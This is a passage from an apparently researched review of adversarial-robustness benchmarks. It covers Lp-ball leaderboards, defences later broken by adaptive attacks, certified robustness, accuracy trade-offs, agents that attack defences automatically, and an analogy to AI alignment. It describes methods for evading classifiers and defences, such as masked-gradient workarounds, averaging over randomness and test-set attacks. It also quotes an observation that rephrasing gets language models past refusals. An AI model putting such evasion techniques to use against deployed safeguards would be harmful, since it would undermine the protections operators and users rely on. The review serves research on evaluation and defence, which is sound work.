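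The best average was 67.76 out of 100, for a model trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks with extra data. A model trained only on L2 attacks came second with 65.44, although attacks of the kind it was trained on made up less than 3% of the test. The L-infinity model from the same paper came seventh. These averages slightly favor the leading models, because the specialists were all ResNet-18 networks and the top three models were much larger. They also aren't robust accuracies, so a model could score well on an attack that hardly any model resists if the specialist did badly too.

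No model did well in the worst case. The best score was 3.30, which means that on at least one attack this model had under 3.3% of the specialist's accuracy. It was therefore right less than 3.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. The three models with the best worst-case scores were trained on LPIPS attacks or with a penalty on unstable internal activity, and they had the lowest clean accuracies of the 16, at around 72%.

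A minimum over 180 attacks is a severe test because a single bad result determines the score. It suits a defender facing an attacker who can try everything and keep whatever works. The average suits a defender who expects a mixture of attacks and doesn't know which will be common. Phishers fall between these cases because they try several tricks but get little feedback on each.

The hardest attacks were the ones that move pixels. No model averaged above 38.48 on elastic warps or above 50.35 on small displacements. The best model on elastic warps was the L-infinity model that came seventh overall, so L-infinity training helps somewhat here, but specialist models do far better. Phishers in Apruzzese and colleagues' sample had stretched logos to get past a detector, and warping is the closest of the nine attack types to this. They had also cropped or omitted logos, which none of the nine covers.

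Dai and colleagues then looked at the ingredients that have raised scores on ordinary leaderboards, changing one at a time. They did this mainly with models trained on LPIPS attacks:

- Adding a million synthetic training images improved clean accuracy and the average score, but left the worst-case score about the same.
- Using a larger network did not help. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally beat ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on both scores, and larger networks did not reliably help after Lp training either.
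- Training for longer raised the average and lowered the worst case, because robustness to elastic warps got worse while robustness to everything else improved.

The leading CIFAR-10 entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, used 300 million synthetic images. On this evidence, the part of its lead that comes from data should bring some protection outside the budget on average. The effect of its size is harder to judge, because large networks may need the extra data to generalise well, and Dai and colleagues tested size and data separately.

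All these attacks still alter an existing picture. Neither benchmark includes an opaque patch with arbitrary content, or an image the attacker makes from scratch, as a spammer can. The closest evidence comes from Reznik and colleagues, who tested leaderboard models on generated pictures. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

### Phishing and network traffic

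For data other than images, a small Lp norm loses even its loose connection with what people notice. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) report in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* that researchers dispute whether the norms have any useful meaning there. They split well-known attacks into parts, recombined them into 576 attacks, and compared these on seven datasets. How well an attack worked depended heavily on the domain, the threat model, and whether the target was a robust model. A set of attacks that gives reliable scores on photographs may therefore give misleading ones on security data.

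Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) ran into this problem in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. They attacked classifiers that detect phishing from web address and page features, and others that detect intrusions from network traffic records. They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and let the attacker change each one by up to 0.3. They scored each classifier by its average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3.

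One of their classifiers was XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. On the phishing data, its accuracy was almost the same with no attacker as against ZOO (0.980), an attack that estimates the gradient by nudging each feature and watching the output. Against Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, its accuracy was 0.362. A decision tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so ZOO's nudges usually changed nothing and gave an estimated gradient of zero. More queries did not help ZOO on this data.

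Rajhans and Khawarev also tried hardening the classifiers by adding attacked examples to the training data. This is simpler than full adversarial training. For a small neural network, the average accuracy rose by 0.08 to 0.12 and clean accuracy fell by 2% to 4%. For the tree-based models, the results under Square Attack varied:

| Classifier | Data | Average accuracy before hardening | After |
|---|---|---|---|
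| XGBoost | Phishing | 0.372 | 0.755 |
| Random forest | Phishing | 0.769 | 0.720 |
| Random forest | Network traffic | 0.184 | 0.340 |

XGBoost also improved by 0.075 on the network data and became more robust to two attacks that were not used in the hardening, so the benefit extended beyond the attack used to harden it. The random forest's decline on the phishing data could be noise, because each figure comes from a single run on 300 examples. Rajhans and Khawarev suggest that the attacked examples were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust.

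All of these gains are inside the ball, which on security data can contain inputs that could never occur. A feature that is either 0 or 1, such as whether a web address contains a certain symbol, has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so after rescaling to unit standard deviation its two values are at least 2 apart. A change of 0.3 can't turn one into the other, and only produces a value that no real address has. In network records, some features constrain others. For example, the number of packets limits the number of bytes, so an attack that changes the two independently can produce a record of impossible traffic.

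Real attackers can make large changes, but not impossible ones. A phisher can add subdomains or make the address much longer, which may move one feature by several standard deviations. The attack on Cylance's malware detector could add any amount of text. Hardening a classifier against small, partly impossible changes might still hinder these tactics if it stops the model from relying on fragile thresholds, but Rajhans and Khawarev's experiments don't show whether it does. They did not require the altered features to be valid, and they leave to future work a test using only altered records that a real attacker could send.

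## How sound are the scores, and what does the robustness cost?

Comparing models across norms and budgets only makes sense if the published scores are right. A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so a high figure may come from a strong defence or a weak attack. Scionis and colleagues point out that AutoAttack can't separate the two, because it has no way to measure how close its result is to the true worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a negative goal, because developers have to show that no attack works but can only report that the ones they tried failed.

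### Defences that failed a second test

According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had shown by mid-2018 that a total of 18 published defences were less robust than reported. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Carlini, Wagner and Anish Athalye then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and broke seven of them in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

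All seven had *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but the gradients gave attacks like PGD no useful direction for finding them. This can happen by accident. If a model gives the right label a probability of almost 1, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stops. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every input value. They divided all its output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its answers because the highest score stays the highest. PGD then gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

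Some papers reported results that cast doubt on their own scores. A model's accuracy should never be higher against a more powerful attacker, because that attacker can always copy a weaker one. Gilmer and colleagues found papers where it was higher, and called this *hardness inversion*. For example, a defence might seem to do better against attackers who have its weights than against those who don't, or against attackers who accept any wrong label than against those who need a particular one. This usually happens because the stronger attacker's search got stuck. RobustBench's warning about Square Attack is an automatic check for the same problem. Finding no inversion is weak evidence that a score is sound, because a developer whose attacks are all weak may not see one.

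*Obfuscated Gradients* recommends that every evaluation include an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final. If the developers change the defence, they need a new attack. It also recommends scoring each image by whichever attack does best on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the test images. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

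AutoAttack, which also scores image by image, showed that most published scores were too high. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower score than the published one in all but two cases, and the gap was more than 10% for 13 models. They presented AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

Adaptive evaluations also became common, but they were often poor. Almost no defences had one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 defences from three leading conferences, almost all with adaptive evaluations, and broke every one. Most of the 13 added no robustness. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Many had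 also combined their idea with adversarial training, and the result was often less robust than adversarial training alone.

The team picked these defences to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all 13 doesn't show how often defences fail across the field. No single strategy would have broken all of them, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

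A more recent case shows how wrong an AutoAttack score can still be. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a defence that needs no adversarial training. It copies the image at several resolutions, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes to each copy, and gives the whole stack to the network. It then combines predictions from the network's inner layers and its last layer, using a rule called CrossMax that stops any single layer from dominating. This helps because an attack that changes the final answer from "dog" to "car" often leaves the inner layers still predicting "dog".

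Under AutoAttack, the defence scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Adding some adversarial training raised these scores to about 78% and 51%. The 78% is higher than any CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench's L-infinity board as of April 2026. Attacks on the model also produced recognisable pictures of the target class instead of noise, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan took as a sign of robustness.

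Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its public code and attacked it. They found that CrossMax was masking the gradient, so they built attacks against a version that averaged the predictions instead, and used the resulting images on the real defence. They also averaged the gradient over many random versions of the input so that the randomness would cancel out. In the table, their own attack starts with the PGD row, and each of the next three rows adds a step.

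| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The team used only 100 test images, which is too few for a precise score but enough to show that the score fell from 62% to about 11%. They needed no new techniques, and an existing check would have exposed the problem earlier. The check modifies a model so that every input is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then tests whether the attack finds it. The attack from the original evaluation passed only 60% of the time.

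The re-evaluation initially had a serious error of its own. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Every round could therefore add another 8/255, up to 160/255 in total. An attack that exceeds the budget doesn't refute a claim about robustness within it. The team had already reported near-zero accuracy when *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented the mistake. They acknowledged and corrected it, and the new version saves the attacked images and scores them with a separate program.

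In the same note, Fort argued that the defence keeps some real robustness when attacks stay within the budget. He reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers, but 20% is less than half of the original 48%. Zhang and colleagues could not test the adversarially trained versions, because neither the models nor their training code is public, so their results don't cover the 78% claim.

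Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks changed what the picture showed. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, most people chose the same wrong answers as the model. Two images are weak evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues also counted invalid images on CIFAR-10, which makes the effect plausible. Zhang and colleagues saw recognisable changes in only some of their attacked images.

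RobustBench would not have accepted the public version of this defence, because it can give different outputs for the same input. Among the models that RobustBench accepts, adaptive attacks have found much smaller errors, such as the 2.2 points that MeanSparse lost on CIFAR-10. The leading models also use adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the only type of defence without a proof that doesn't end up broken. The top scores are therefore probably correct to within a few points under the benchmark's rules. Scionis and colleagues' attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 models under L-infinity when compared across all budgets, so some adversarial examples probably remain unfound.

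### AI agents as testers

AI agents can read a paper, write code and run it, so we can now test the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a description of a defence and its code, and tests whether they can produce images that defeat it. The benchmark has 51 real implementations of published defences and 24 from a teaching course, whose writers made them easy to analyse.

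An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of the teaching exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences succeeded on 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. The models may have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results. These figures are from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what current agents can do, because the models tested are now old.

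Building the benchmark also showed how hard it is to check published scores. The team found 211 papers that proposed defences and had public code, but could run the code for only 46. Most of the other code failed because of outdated software or missing instructions, which doesn't mean the papers' results were wrong.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness removes the uncertainty about whether someone will find a better attack. The most widely applicable method is *randomised smoothing*. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the model gives most often. If σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and p₂ an upper limit on the share that get the runner-up, then no change with an L2 length below

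$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ at 0.25, p₁ at 90% and p₂ at 10%, r is about 0.32, which is below the L2 leaderboard's budget of 0.5. The method estimates the shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability. Other methods give exact proofs by tracking every possible change through the network, but they restrict its design and become very expensive for large models.

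Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) accept these proofs in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, but argue that people misunderstand what they protect. A certificate gives a distance from an input within which the model's label can't change, but it doesn't guarantee that the label is right. A model that gave every input the same label would earn a certificate for all of them.

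A certificate can apply to a wrong label. This hardly matters on a leaderboard, because the test images have known labels and certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. In use, nobody knows the right label in advance. An attacker can submit an image that has already been altered, and if the model gives it the wrong label consistently enough under noise, that label gets a certificate. The certificate then guarantees that small further changes won't restore the right answer.

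The certificate also covers only the norm it was computed for, so it usually doesn't cover a rotated or shifted image. Cullen and colleagues add that publishing the certified distance can help attackers, because it rules out a region they would otherwise have to search. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users and worry that a company with a "guaranteed" model might neglect other protections.

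*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the distance certified by randomised smoothing is typically so short that a change can exceed it and still be invisible to people. It concludes that no existing defence combines proof, practical robustness and scalability to large models.

### Sending unaltered images

Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues describe a *test-set attack* that exploits this, in which the attacker sends unmodified images until the model misclassifies one. Every defence they surveyed makes some errors on test images, so all of them are vulnerable to this attack, and a defence that raises the error rate makes the model more vulnerable to it.

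If the attacker draws images at random, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy will misread one in 100 on average, and a classifier with 93% will misread about one in 14. After 20 images, the chance of at least one error is about 18% at 99% accuracy and 77% at 93%. The attack only works for someone who can use any misread image, so it doesn't suit the ad network, which needs one particular advert to be misread.

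For fun, users of a phone app that recognises hot dogs posted pictures of other things that had fooled it, including a granola bar and a traffic cone. Gilmer and colleagues tried an almost equally simple attack on the best MNIST defence of the time, drawing a line at a random angle across each digit. They needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel compared the 186 robust models with ordinary ones to measure how much clean accuracy the robust models lose. The table shows the average difference in percentage points. The matched comparison uses an ordinary network of the same design, or a closely related one if no figure exists for that design. The other two columns use the best ordinary model for each dataset.

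| Leaderboard | Average clean accuracy of robust models | Difference from matched networks | Difference from best ordinary model | Same, ten most robust models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 87.49% | −7.59 | −12.01 | −5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 91.79% | −3.50 | −7.71 | −5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 66.61% | −17.47 | −29.47 | −21.21 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 73.12% | −8.52 | −17.88 | −13.06 |

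The matched comparison gives a better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training than a comparison with the best ordinary models, which often have newer or larger designs. It is still rough, since about half of the matches are to a related network instead of the same one. When Bunzel used only exact matches, the average loss ranged from 4.0 points on the CIFAR-10 L2 board to 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Many robust models also had extra training images that their matched networks lacked, which would make the loss look smaller than it is.

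For someone choosing a model to use, the relevant comparison is with the best ordinary model. The loss of clean accuracy is larger by that comparison, and much larger on the harder datasets. On CIFAR-10, the most robust models lose less than the average robust model, so gains in robust accuracy there have not required ever greater losses of clean accuracy.

### How many attacks justify the loss?

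Suppose an undefended model has 99% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while a defended one has 93% and 74%. These are round figures for illustration, close to those of the best ordinary and robust models on CIFAR-10. If p is the share of inputs that someone has attacked within the budget, the defended model makes fewer errors when

$$0.07(1-p)+0.26\,p \;<\; 0.01(1-p)+p$$

The left side gives the defended model's errors on ordinary and attacked inputs, and the right side gives the undefended model's. Collecting terms gives 0.06(1 − p) < 0.74p, so p must exceed 0.06/0.80, or 7.5%.

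| Share of inputs attacked | Errors per 10,000 inputs, undefended | Errors per 10,000 inputs, defended |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 700 |
| 1% | 199 | 719 |
| 7.5% | 843 | 843 |
| 10% | 1,090 | 890 |

The earlier comparison with RobustBench's undefended classifier gave a threshold of about 1.5%, because that classifier's clean accuracy is only 94.78%. Using a better ordinary model raises the threshold to 7.5%. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.8%.

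An inflated robust accuracy can change which model is more accurate overall. "Ensemble everything everywhere" has 88.9% clean accuracy and scored 61.8% under AutoAttack, so it would beat the 99% model once 14% of inputs were attacks. With its re-evaluated robust accuracy of 10.9%, the threshold rises to 48%.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, in which one defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A second defended model had higher clean accuracy than the first and higher robust accuracy than the undefended one, but whatever the share of attacks, one of those two models did better. So a good balance of the two scores doesn't by itself make a model worth using.

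Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper with Gilmer, disagreed with his colleagues about how to weigh the two kinds of error. They argued that a model that errs on more of the possible inputs should only be easier to attack, and that a defence that raises test error should be assumed to make a system less secure. Goodfellow replied that the number of possible errors usually matters less than how easily attackers can find and repeat them, and whether the same errors work on other models. For example, the *fast gradient sign method* takes a single step from an image in the direction that raises the loss. It produces one point per image, a negligible fraction of all inputs, yet most undefended models misclassify it.

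In Goodfellow's view, a defended model with more ordinary errors could still be safer, because an attacker would have to find those errors by chance. How much safer depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who can use any misread image can find one by trial and error and reuse it. One who needs a particular image misread has only a 7% chance against the defended model in the example if they leave the image unaltered, but will always succeed against the undefended model by altering it within the budget. Goodfellow thought developers should estimate the conditions their model will face, since assuming there are no attackers is usually too optimistic and assuming every input is an attack is usually too pessimistic.

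## What is the case for the benchmark as a testbed?

Weighing clean accuracy against robust accuracy judges a model by the attacks it would stop in use, but many researchers use the benchmark for other reasons. In their 2019 guide to testing defences, Carlini and colleagues list three reasons to measure robustness: to stop an attacker, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to see how far machines still are from human abilities. Only the first requires the test to resemble what a real attacker does.

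### Must a secure model pass the test?

Carlini and colleagues call the Lp rule "highly limited" and accept that passing the test does not make a model robust to realistic attacks. But they write that a model that lacks Lp robustness will "almost certainly" lack robustness under more realistic threat models too. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (ICML 2026), Rando, Zhang and colleagues likewise describe Lp robustness as necessary but not sufficient. They cite the 2018 critique by Gilmer and colleagues for this, but Gilmer and colleagues are more sceptical, concluding that without knowledge of the attacker's limits, greater robustness has no clear relationship to security.

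The necessary-condition argument is a statement about sets. Let B(x) be the ball around an image x with the correct label y, and let R(x) be everything a realistic attacker could submit in its place. If the ball lies wholly inside R(x), then

$$B(x)\subseteq R(x)\;\Longrightarrow\;\min_{z\in R(x)}\mathbf{1}\big[f(z)=y\big]\;\le\;\min_{z\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}\big[f(z)=y\big]$$

because a larger set contains every failure of the smaller one and perhaps others. Averaged over the test images, accuracy against the realistic attacker can't exceed robust accuracy. The pirate who streams a boxing match comes close to meeting the condition, since anyone who can crop a picture can also shift its colours by a few levels.

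Lp-ball benchmarks assume an attacker who can set pixel values directly, and some attackers cannot. Somebody with paint and stickers can alter a stop sign but not the sky behind it, and the camera then adds blur, noise and a changing angle. This attacker cannot produce most of the images in the ball around a camera frame. A model could fail on many of those images and still read every sign the attacker can produce. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often assume, without saying so, that the attacker controls the model's input values directly. They name malware detection as a field where this is doubtful, because the attacker edits a program and the detector receives features computed from it.

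Invalid images also break the inclusion. A pirate needs the match to remain visible, so an image in the ball that shows nothing recognisable is useless to them. Removing such images from Bartoldson and colleagues' test raised their model's score by about six points, so the published figure may be about six points too low to serve as a ceiling when the attacker must preserve the content.

The condition can also hold while the conclusion fails, because an attacker who is free to send any image in the ball still has to find one that fools the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban someone the first time they upload a prohibited picture. That person gets one try and can't see the classifier's gradients, so the classifier could have zero robust accuracy and still catch nearly everything such users send.

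Carlini and colleagues would answer with *Kerckhoffs' principle*, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They allow a defender to keep a secret if the defender can replace it easily after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Unlike a cryptographic key, a model's weights meet neither condition, since replacing them means training again and outsiders can build a working copy from the model's answers, as the researchers who attacked Proofpoint did. This is a good reason to test against a well-informed attacker, but such a test gives a pessimistic estimate of security for a site that bans people after one attempt.

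A classifier may also be only one part of a product, so its failure need not make the whole product fail. Apple's face unlocking, for example, compares a depth map and a heat map as well as a photograph, and a voice assistant can announce each command it receives. The necessary-condition argument is strongest for a model that works alone, on inputs the attacker controls completely, with weights the attacker can obtain. The ad-blockers that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, and agents built on open models, come fairly close to meeting these conditions.

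A higher benchmark score raises the upper limit on a model's accuracy against less restricted attackers, but not necessarily the accuracy itself. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best MNIST defence of 2018, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity budget. Their attack changed only the empty background, leaving each digit and a two-pixel margin around it untouched. A person could still read every digit, but the defence classified none of them correctly.

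### Searching for rare failures

The case for the ball as a reliability test needs no attacker at all. Suppose a system fails at random once in a billion uses. The chance that a million trials will show the fault is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0009995$$

or just under 0.1%. A tester who wanted a 95% chance of seeing it would need about three billion trials. A million clean runs therefore look the same whether the system fails once in a billion uses or never. Carlini and colleagues argue that a deliberate search can tell the two apart. If a powerful attacker tries to make the system misbehave and can't, that is strong evidence that no accident will do it either.

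Searching for errors can be much more sensitive than testing random inputs. Gilmer, Goodfellow and others trained networks on a synthetic dataset simple enough for them to measure tiny error rates. An attacker could reliably find mistakes even when a network made fewer than one error per 100 million random inputs. These networks were already about as robust in L2 as their error rates allowed, so they could become more robust only by becoming more accurate. Gilmer and colleagues noted that nobody had shown such a tight link between error rate and robustness for photographs.

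The same sensitivity makes a failed test hard to interpret. An undefended classifier can fail on every attacked image and still label nearly all ordinary ones correctly. Random changes disturb networks much less than optimised ones do. A search can show that a failure exists somewhere in the ball, but it does not estimate how often chance would produce it, and an engineer deciding whether a car is safe needs to know both. A fault lowers robust accuracy by the same amount whether random noise would hit it every day or almost never.

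A failed attack is evidence only against misbehaviour due to randomness that stays within the attacker's limits, such as slight sensor noise. Carlini and colleagues write that it is evidence against misbehaviour due to "any" unforeseen randomness, but fog and fallen signs are outside those limits. Their argument supports looking for worst cases in general, but it supports using the Lp ball only for the small disturbances that the ball contains.

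### Claims that others can refute

Carlini and colleagues hold that researchers need a threat model even when they have no interest in security, because a scientific claim must be refutable. A developer might claim that a classifier is "robust to adversarial examples". If any image counts, a critic can refute the claim by substituting a different picture. If only realistic images count, the developer can reject each counterexample as unrealistic, and no experiment can settle the matter. If the claim covers only changes of up to 8/255 in L-infinity, a critic can refute it with one altered image. Finding that image may take weeks, but anyone can check it in less than a second by measuring its largest difference from the original and running the model once.

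The rule also applies to critics. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claims robustness to L2 changes no longer than 1.5. An attack that fools it with an L-infinity change below 0.1 shows something useful about its limits, but does not break it. Fort relied on this rule when he objected to the first attack on his defence.

Norm balls also let researchers label images automatically. Gilmer and colleagues explain that researchers first used the ball to extend the labels they already had. If no change below a certain size alters what an image shows, every point near a labelled photograph has the same label, and a program can score a model on those points without further human labelling. The ball covers a tiny fraction of all possible images, but the rest are hard to label automatically. The assumption fails for the invalid images on CIFAR-10.

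Gilmer and colleagues accept that a measurable rule attracts research, citing the number of papers on it. They are troubled that a single metric dominates the field when later work keeps overturning the reported values. But those reversals are also evidence in the rule's favour, because researchers could refute the defences only because their developers had made claims definite enough to be wrong. An exact rule still doesn't make the question it settles important.

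### A toy problem and its solutions

Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced the Lp test as a toy problem. They wanted a task where solutions were easy to evaluate, and they hoped those solutions would carry over to other tasks. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, reported that they had not. The best methods optimise the metric directly by training on the attacks the test uses, and the resulting robustness did not seem to extend to other threat models.

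Tests on unforeseen attacks found that robustness partly transfers to other attacks, so the 2018 verdict was somewhat too harsh. The complaint about method still stands, because a toy problem is useful when solving it forces people to discover something they can use elsewhere, and adversarial training lets developers raise the score without explaining why networks fail. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial examples to *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. They apply it to classifiers, whose outputs an attacker optimises against, but it also applies to the leaderboard, where developers optimise for the score.

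Goodfellow added a footnote to the 2018 paper defending work on small changes as basic research that might matter for security later if it reveals something fundamental about deep networks. His co-authors similarly suggested that researchers present defences against small changes as contributions to machine learning, since an error found by an optimiser is still worth removing.

Rando and colleagues revive the case for toy problems now that the field has moved on to language models, where researchers have no agreed definition of success or of the attacker's limits. They want each paper to say whether it demonstrates a real vulnerability or aims at scientific understanding. For understanding, they recommend formal sub-problems modelled on the Lp ball. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on carefully scoped problems, there is little hope for the vaguer ones.

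That inference depends on the scoped problem being easier in every respect, and the Lp problem isn't. Its attacker has the weights and unlimited attempts, while the defender cannot add a monitor, a second sensor or a human reviewer. More than a decade of failure on the Lp problem is strong evidence that nobody knows how to make a single network reliable against a well-informed attacker, but weaker evidence about defenders who have other tools. Rando and colleagues fairly present the opposing view, that researchers dropped the toy problem because they were finally attempting the real one.

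### A small version of the alignment problem

Carlini and colleagues' third motive for studying robustness is to measure how far machines are from people. Even on tasks where a network is more accurate than people, an attacker can often push its accuracy down to that of random guessing or far below that of the least informed person. (Some attacks also fool people who see the image only briefly.) Carlini and colleagues infer that networks and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways.

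Some researchers go further and see in this a small version of *AI alignment*, the problem of making an AI system act on human intentions. People can recognise a tortoise but can't write down the rule they use, so developers train a network on labelled examples. The network then agrees with people on almost every image they check. Its failures are so rare that random testing misses them, yet nearly every photograph has one close by, which an optimiser can find in seconds. If developers teach human values through examples in the same way, the result could also do well in ordinary tests and have the same kind of hidden failures. An advantage of studying the problem in vision is that people rarely dispute the right answer.

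The software developer and writer Simon Willison (2024) quotes Nicholas Carlini comparing the alignment of language models with the defence of image classifiers. Carlini says it is easy to make a model look aligned, because it will refuse when somebody asks how to end humanity, but there are countless ways to rephrase the question until it answers. He says image researchers had a much simpler objective, keeping the original label, yet they wrote thousands of papers and had great trouble finding defences that worked.

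Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, turn the analogy into a measurement. They take all the images that a network assigns to a class, say "cat", with more than 90% confidence, and call this set the network's *perceptual manifold* for cats. They want to know how many independent directions the set spreads in, compared with real pictures of cats. The procedure for a CIFAR-10 network is:

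1. Fill an image with random noise, which almost never looks like anything.
2. Adjust the pixels by gradient steps that raise the network's confidence in "cat", keeping every value between 0 and 1.
3. Stop when the confidence passes 90%, and save the image.
4. Repeat many times, and work out how much the saved images vary along each of the 3,072 possible directions.
5. Combine the variances λ into one number, the *participation ratio*.

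$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The participation ratio, d, is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 3,072 if it is equal in every direction. Real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class have a participation ratio of about 10, whereas an undefended network's set for the same class has one of about 3,060. On ImageNet, an undefended network's set takes up over 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, which is why the title includes the word "exponential". CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, had sets just as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

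Salvatore and colleagues propose that this explains adversarial examples. If the set of "cats" fills nearly all of the space, every picture of a dog is close to it. They work this out for an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D, and find that the expected squared distance from a random point is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2$$

where R is the typical radius. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds one sixth, the average squared gap between two random values from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 the squared distance falls from about 500 for a thin ellipsoid to about 50 for a full one.

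They then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, including leaderboard models. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets that were further from random noise. The most robust still had an average participation ratio of about 250. Nearly all the images sampled from the sets looked like noise, but in a model with 71% robust accuracy, the lowest-dimensional classes produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

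These results favour the benchmark in that robust accuracy goes along with a difference in behaviour very far from any test photograph. The squared distance from noise to the set reaches about 600 in the best models, so the distance is more than 24, while no change inside the main leaderboard's ball is longer than 1.74. However, Reznik and colleagues found no clear link between robust accuracy and human judgements, so it remains uncertain how much closer the robust models are to human perception.

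The explanation is less certain than the correlation. The search starts from noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, and stops once the network is confident. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change, so its saved images are still nearly noise and keep the noise's high dimension. To that extent, the participation ratio is another measure of fragility rather than evidence of its cause. The 90% threshold also treats the networks unequally. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on test images, while robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident on images they get right. Since 90% is extreme for a robust network, the set of images above it may be smaller for that reason alone. Nobody has yet lowered the dimension directly and checked whether robustness follows.

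Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment and warn that the full problem may be harder. Their analogy covers one part of alignment, in which someone is looking for gaps between what people meant to teach a model and what it learned. It is of little help in understanding a system that pursues a harmful goal with no attacker present. The leaderboard also measures only failures near a photograph, whereas most images in the sets that Salvatore and colleagues sampled are far from any photograph.

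### Testbeds without a norm ball

Researchers who accept the need for a testbed can still prefer a different one. Gilmer and colleagues suggested keeping whole types of changes, such as rotations or altered backgrounds, out of training and then measuring ordinary accuracy on them. This test needs no worst-case search, so later attacks don't overturn its scores. They expected it to be more reliable than the Lp test but not a complete solution, because an intelligent attacker does more damage than random changes do.

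Kang and colleagues combined the two ideas by holding out types of attack and still searching for the worst case within each. They also had to choose a range of sizes for each attack, since the attacks share no natural unit. The smallest size was roughly where a specialist model began to do worse than on clean images, and the largest was where its accuracy fell below 25% or the images began to confuse people. These sizes are less arbitrary than 8/255, though they depend on how good specialists were in 2019.

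The rule that developers should not train on the six attacks depends on trust, since anyone can download the code, and an attack is no longer unforeseen once it is published. The Lp leaderboard does not have this weakness, because developers openly train on the test's own attack and the score is meant to remain valid when they do. A held-out suite measures generalisation better but becomes less reliable as people use it.

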